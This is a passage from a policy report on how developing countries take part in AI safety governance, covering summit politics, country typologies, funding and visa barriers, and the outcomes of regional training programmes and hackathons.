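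Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology. The Tech Policy Press article had made a related argument in 2024, warning that calls to pause or contain AI could entrench large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere.

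The worry is reasonable, but whether it comes true depends on the design of the limits. A cap on the most powerful models would first restrict American and Chinese companies, and Pakistan is far from reaching it. But restrictions on exporting chips or releasing model weights could deny Pakistan technology that others already have. Governments that want support for a slowdown could offer access to existing models in return.

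None of this yet tests Adan's prediction that governments which join early will stay committed later, because there is no binding global agreement on AI for them to honour or abandon.

### Did wider participation push catastrophic risk off the agenda?

The sequence of summits seems to support this criticism. Bletchley concentrated on safety, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, Paris emphasised economic opportunity, and New Delhi promoted the spread of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes the original vision of a safety summit as having "diluted over time". Participation grew over the same period: 29 governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 61 countries endorsed the Paris one, and 90 endorsed New Delhi's.

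But the change began before a developing country hosted a summit, and rich governments led much of it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in favour of deregulation and more computing power. In February the US and UK refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In June the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

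The G7 is a useful comparison because it has no members from the Global South. Its leaders' June 2025 statement on AI, *AI for Prosperity*, dealt mainly with energy and with adoption by governments and small businesses. These seven rich countries therefore moved away from catastrophic risk without a wider membership.

India had some influence on the change, since it co-chaired the Paris summit with France and then chose the themes for New Delhi. Nigeria's speech shows that some southern governments dislike an emphasis on danger. But Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Their presence did not stop that summit from discussing such harm.

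Four summits, each with a different host, are too few to distinguish the effect of who was invited from the effect of a new American president. The timing makes it unlikely that wider participation started the change, though it probably made it easier for India to continue in the same direction. AI safety was under discussion again by September 2026. After several AI safety breaches, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment and independent evaluation of frontier models, which 22 leaders supported. The most prominent dismissal that month came from Trump, who called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

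### Seats or capability

Cai and Guan (2026) think the debate focuses too much on attendance. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report Fudan University published for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, they warn against "Southern romanticism", meaning the defense of developing countries' right to speak while ignoring how much their capabilities and interests differ. They expect these countries to cooperate on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages, but not to form a united southern bloc.

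They sort countries into four types, according to what a government can do and what it wants from AI policy:

| Type | Usual approach | Examples, with number of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria (28), Kenya (19), Rwanda (3) |
| Rule-balancing | Adopt flexible regional guidelines | Indonesia (198), Malaysia (115) |
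| Sovereignty-shaping | Build national computing power and promote their own rules | India (296), Brazil (214), UAE (57) |
| External-embedding | Take rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Costa Rica (12), Cambodia (10) |

The types help explain why Nigeria and India want different things, but the boundaries between types are loose. Uruguay ranks 55th in the index of government AI readiness that Cai and Guan use, yet it is in the external-embedding group, which supposedly has the weakest capability. Mexico ranks lower, at 77th, and is in the sovereignty-shaping group. Cai and Guan acknowledge that their classification involves judgement and that a country may fit different types on different issues.

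One paper argues that inclusion depends mainly on "capability provision" rather than "seats at the table". A government needs to be able to evaluate models, write sensible procurement contracts, build datasets and obtain computing power. The paper also observes that developing countries have the most say in forums with the least binding force, such as the UN General Assembly, and much less influence in technical standards bodies and export control arrangements, which matter more in practice.

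New Delhi fits this argument well, since dozens of new signatures produced no obligations. But a government that learns to evaluate models still needs access to the meetings where others agree on the tests, and nine of the top 60 AI nations were among the 118 countries that belonged to none of the initiatives the UN counted. Governments can also gain expertise through joint testing and shared safety evaluations, which usually require membership in a group.

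Cai and Guan propose that each region have a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end chips, and that each of the least developed countries have three to five certified technical regulators within three years. The second target indicates how few such regulators these countries have now.

Their figures show a large gap in resources but need careful reading. They give two counts of American data centres, over 5,400 from Stanford University's AI Index and 4,438 from the website Data Center Map. Data Center Map also lists about 500 each in Germany and the UK, 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. These counts ignore the size of each site. As a measure of strength in AI, they would wrongly put Germany ahead of China, and India close behind China.

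Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $344.7 billion worldwide, including $285.9 billion (about 83%) in the US and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state spending, so the comparison understates China's effort. Most of the Global South still clearly lacks money for AI, since the US, China and the UK together account for 88% of the total.

China has an interest in how governments answer the question of seats and capability. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese companies already sell cloud computing across Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If poorer countries decide that their main need is affordable infrastructure and open-weight models, Chinese suppliers will be among those who benefit most. China also gains diplomatically when decisions move to the UN, where developing countries have far more votes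 than the G7. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report written largely by researchers at Chinese institutions, recommends a system centred on the UN.

Cai and Guan describe China's diplomacy in flattering terms, but most of their data come from Stanford, UN agencies and other foreign sources. They also mention the danger of depending on Chinese technology. They recommend that contracts with any foreign supplier, including Chinese ones, let a government move its data elsewhere, audit the models and train local engineers to take over.

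## Careers and community building outside the main AI countries

Governments need skilled people to evaluate AI models and negotiate good contracts. Organisers in low- and middle-income countries have written about how people there can enter AI safety and governance, and what stops them. These organisers know the obstacles first-hand, but most also run a project that needs money or applicants, which gives them a reason to stress the obstacles and describe their own results favourably.

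Organisers from India, Malaysia and Colombia wrote a guide to many kinds of career for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. They advise newcomers to start by building skills, credentials and contacts, and to improve their English, which they need to take part in the movement's main decisions. After that, the organisers recommend usually choosing global problems over local ones, because the world's most important problem is unlikely to exist only in a newcomer's own country.

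The authors allow exceptions for people with unusual local knowledge or contacts, and for people in large countries. Work on a national problem in India, China or Brazil can still reach hundreds of millions of people, and they think policy jobs there may be particularly valuable. They add that some global problems, such as pandemics, need local institutions to act.

These exceptions cover a lot of AI governance. For example, an official in Brasília who drafts rules for advanced AI is working on a global problem through a local job. The first piece of advice, to build skills, is harder to follow because it takes time and money that many readers lack. The authors recognise this and suggest taking a salaried job in a related field while learning.

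### When to approach governments

One policy adviser spent six to eight months drafting recommendations for governments and institutions in places such as Chile, Lesotho and Malaysia. In July 2025, the adviser wrote that newcomers had a large opportunity to contribute. Some consultations had received fewer than ten public submissions, and one policy document contained the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A single good submission might correct such a mistake with little effort. However, the adviser gave no example of a government changing its text in response, and officials can ignore submissions just as easily when they receive only a few.

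In 2023, a Brazilian organiser of Condor Camp, a residential programme that introduced students to catastrophic risks, urged more caution. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, had collapsed in November 2022. Professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico were warning students that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult. The organiser feared that after one amateurish meeting with safety advocates, officials would turn to other interest groups.

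The organiser also worried that outreach could speed up AI development, because governments that learn how important AI is may want to catch up. Some recruits had already left poorer countries for safety fellowships and ended up in capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful. To limit these dangers, new groups should start with a small training project, such as teaching a few colleagues, then get feedback from experienced people, and only then approach senior policymakers.

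Newcomers can now join existing courses and research programmes instead of creating their own. Raising AI with officials is also normal now that most delegations mention it at the UN. Waiting has become riskier, because Peru already has binding AI rules and Brazil's Congress has been considering a detailed bill. There is also less reason to fear alerting governments to AI's importance, since India and Brazil want their own computing power regardless of what safety groups tell them. But a bad first meeting can still harm a group's reputation, and people trained in safety may still take capabilities jobs.

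The two views conflict less than they seem. A small group can write a consultation response and ask an experienced researcher to check it, with little risk to anyone's reputation. The organiser's caution applies more to beginners who want to found a think tank or brief ministers.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has roughly followed the cautious sequence. It began in 2024 and ran courses and a research fellowship. In *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH seeks up to $45,000 to pay staff for six months, including someone to lead a planned think tank that would advise local politicians.

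Technical governance research does not depend on a government's cooperation. It deals with questions such as how to check that a company has respected a limit on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the race to build AI far more capable than people, offered a fellowship in this area in 2026 that people could do remotely.

The career advice that recommends this research to people outside the US also suggests that their countries endorse a treaty banning such AI. The evidence for that idea is thin. In a wargame at a conference, the team playing the EU proposed a treaty, and the teams playing the US and China signed it. Leicht's objection to using a government's limited influence for global missions also applies here.

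### Missing institutions in Latin America and Africa

A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 found people following three strategies. Some join established institutions in rich countries. Others build regional technology, such as LatamGPT, an open model coordinated in Chile and trained on local texts. The third strategy, which the researcher favours, is to adapt foreign methods to Latin American conditions and produce findings useful elsewhere. The researcher calls this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after an idea of Brazil's modernists in the 1920s.

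MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, is an example of the third strategy. Researchers gave models harmful requests in English and Portuguese about different minority groups, and found that whether a model refused could depend sharply on the group targeted. Brazilian researchers have an advantage in this kind of work because they know the language and the local prejudices. By contrast, the mapping exercise found no systematic safety tests for LatamGPT.

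Latin America's main gap in AI safety is a lack of permanent institutions. No government in the region runs an AI safety institute. The researcher found no university laboratory for technical alignment work, though that may be slightly too strong, because BAISH lists a group at the University of Buenos Aires that studies alignment and evaluates AI systems. People do much of the research at weekend hackathons or as volunteers, so few projects grow into longer programmes.

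Two of the best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for Condor Camp, and Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* lists a later one of $652,465. Together they exceed the mapping exercise's estimate of roughly $800,000 for all Open Philanthropy grants in the region. Most of the money for safety groups comes from a few foreign donors, so one donor's decision can close a programme. This reliance on foreign money also makes some local institutions suspect that the groups serve a foreign agenda.

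An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, describes similar shortages, saying that fewer than a dozen people work on AI safety in Africa, most of them alongside another job, and that there is almost no funding. That headcount is probably too low, since 25 people contributed to Segun and colleagues' African agenda alone. When a reader pointed to several existing African groups, the organiser agreed that more was happening than outsiders could see.

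The organiser also reports that people on Nigerian courses ask why nobody told them about catastrophic risk before. But they chose to take a course, so they may be more receptive than the officials Oladimeji met, who cared more about economic sovereignty.

### Visas, money and language

According to *Citizenship privilege harms science* (2024), an article in Nature, citizens of 132 of 134 Global South countries need a visa to visit the United States, compared with those of only 20 of 61 Global North countries. In April 2024, the next available appointment at the US consulate in Bogotá was almost two years away. Ilahuka (2026) reports in *The Turning of the Travel Tides* that the US has also introduced visa bonds of $5,000 to $15,000 for some visitors.

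Europe is also difficult to enter. Africans spent about €60 million on rejected Schengen visa applications in 2024, according to research reported in TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025).

These figures cover travellers in general, but AI researchers have had the same trouble. Fortune (2019) reported that more than half of the African researchers invited to the 2018 Black in AI workshop in Montreal missed it because of visa delays or refusals. Even UN meetings can be impossible to attend without a sponsor. In Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant from Nepal says that a project supporting wider participation made it possible to attend the 2026 Global Dialogue.

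Travel costs have led some organisers to question whether global recruiting is worthwhile. In *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, Kaleem (2023) estimated that bringing someone from South Africa or India to a conference in the US or UK often costs about four times as much as bringing a local person. Kaleem, who grew up in South Africa and moved to the US for university, had come to think that effective altruism should use its limited funds to recruit a few influential people, and he felt guilty about how much the movement had spent on him.

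Several readers disagreed. One argued that money goes further in poorer countries, and that Delhi and Nairobi should take priority over less influential British universities. The reader also noted that officials from very small countries can have outsized influence in international organisations.

In June 2026, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a hackathon with 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Bogotá site cost $104 per participant, according to Gelves (2026) in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The two Mexican sites cost about $35 per participant, according to AI Safety México in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*. Kaleem's figure is therefore a better argument against flying people to conferences than against supporting groups in their own countries.

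These events are cheap partly because people work unpaid. Gelves organised the Bogotá site in his spare time, and he considers organisers' time a tighter limit than money or talent. BAISH relies on 16 volunteers, and its directors have paid part-time staff out of their own money.

Unpaid work is an even bigger obstacle for people who already have a career. A former editor in Russian-language media, who later moved to the US, describes entry routes that suit students with few obligations. Someone with children or a mortgage can rarely take an unpaid fellowship. If they watch a conference online, they hear the talks but get few of the introductions that lead to jobs. The former editor proposes short, paid, part-time tasks, which would also let employers judge newcomers' work.

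It is easier to teach people about AI safety than to provide them with an income for working on it. After a week-long camp in South Africa in 2024, the number of participants who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier fell from 15 to 8, while the number who saw funding as a barrier rose from 5 to 10, according to Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*. Participants may have learned at the camp how few paid jobs there were.

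The former editor warns that native English speakers may mistake unfamiliar phrasing or a different style of argument for unclear thinking. AI Safety México ran its event mainly in Spanish and found that this removed a real barrier. Using Spanish helps people get started, but they will still need English for most jobs abroad.

### Moving to a hub or staying

Career advisers often recommend moving to a city with many AI safety organisations, such as London or San Francisco, but many people would need a new immigration status to do so. In the question *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026), writing from Latin America, noted that many influential policy jobs require US citizenship. In *How important is it to immigrate to USA*, a doctor considered spending five more years in medicine to secure US permanent residency. The doctor was unsure, but guessed that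 living there might triple their impact or even increase it tenfold.

The July 2026 post *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* argues that people in effective altruism overestimate the value of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months, and that cheaper places give them more time and savings for risky projects. One person in the discussion had moved to Paraguay and saved 80–90% of their earnings. Another, who had left London for Melbourne, suspected that their impact had dropped a lot because conversations were less useful and time zones made meetings difficult.

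According to the post, a cheaper area may particularly suit people such as parents, those in lower-paid fields and those who already have strong networks. A newcomer in Lagos or Lima has no such network yet and may gain more from a few months in a hub.

Whether to move also depends on the job. A person who wants to work for a frontier AI company will usually need to move. Moving could be a mistake for someone who wants to advise their own government, because they would lose local contacts. Remote research is somewhere in between. An early-career adviser in Chile says people there strongly prefer local work, but thinks most of the best opportunities are in the US, China, the UK and the EU.

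Five years is a long time to spend in an unrelated job for a benefit nobody has measured. A temporary placement is a quicker test. Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* advertised funded placements of three to six months at established organisations, with a possible job afterwards. Some communities outside the hubs have also benefited from people who worked in the field abroad and then advised groups at home. Leicht wants training routes that let people serve their home countries, but a placement that ends in a job offer from the host encourages them to stay abroad.

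Another option is to build hubs in places that more people can reach. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* presents Cape Town as cheaper than British and American cities, and as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere. The research organisation PIBBSS chose Cape Town for a fellowship of about 20 people from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive $3,000 a month, accommodation and a return flight, but PIBBSS mainly seeks people with doctoral-level research experience.

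### Training programmes and what happened afterwards

Programmes publish far more about participants and costs than about later careers:

| Programme | Participants | Cost | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, South Africa, 2024 | 24 | $61,004 in total | A third applied for entry-level posts or fellowships; 8% reached later stages of selection |
| BAISH, Buenos Aires, since 2024 | Over 80 on courses | Seeking $27,000–45,000 for staff | At least 5 members in full-time safety jobs, including directors |
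| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town, 2026 | 10 | About $20,500 per fellow | Research projects and a public showcase |
| Bogotá hackathon site, 2026 | 33 | About $3,430 in total | 11 projects; 4 won prizes or honourable mentions |
| Mexican hackathon sites, 2026 | 65 | About $35 per person | 19 projects; one chosen for a further fellowship |

Condor Camp has some of the best data on later careers. It followed up its second group of Brazilian students after 12 months and its third after six, and 70% responded. It reports that 4% were in AI safety positions, including fellowships, and 25% were working on community building. The people who did not reply may have been less likely to stay in the field. The camp also asked its latest group whether they would have achieved similar results without it, and 82% thought this unlikely, though they could only guess.

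BAISH also reports that 20 members won places on outside fellowships and training programmes. Its own research fellowship grew from six people in its first round to 15 in its second. ILINA, a programme for Africans that Cecil Abungu represents, has sought funding to give its junior researchers $12,000 stipends. ILINA says its members have joined leading AI governance organisations, but does not say how many in its funding appeal.

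Competitive selection makes a programme's results hard to interpret. The Cape Town fellowship accepted about one applicant in 100, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. People selected this way might have done well without the programme. Organisers could learn more by also following applicants who narrowly missed a place. Only two of the eight countries the foundation lists for its fellows, South Africa and Sudan, are in Africa, so a programme held in Africa does not necessarily train mostly Africans.

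Judges scored all 216 hackathon projects, which allows a rare comparison between sites. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top 20%, compared with about two for an average site of that size. Mexico had one of its 19 projects in the top 20% and four in the top half, both well below average. AI Safety México considers this result notable for beginners, but most people at the Bogotá site were also new to safety research. Weekend projects are also a poor guide to careers. In Bogotá, 14 of 16 survey respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety, though Gelves himself advises caution about this figure.

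Training for policymakers reaches more governments. A four-month course on AI had 55 graduates from 22 African countries in early 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance* describes another programme, which covers ethics and accountability. These courses may do more than a student camp to help governments write rules and contracts, but they may not cover catastrophic risk.

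Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the February launch of what its founders call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The five founding partners include groups in India, Brazil and Africa. They plan projects on multilingual tests, gender-related harm, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems.

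At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation illustrated the need for multilingual tests with a local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking. It translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. In May, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* announced that the network would produce a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build and use AI systems in these countries.

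The University of Cape Town hosts another new centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with support from a British and Canadian programme, iAfrica reported. The university's *Impact & Outcomes* sets a target of training more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose centre helped found the Global South network, warned at the network's launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once. He urged them to coordinate and to focus on problems that need researchers in more than one country.
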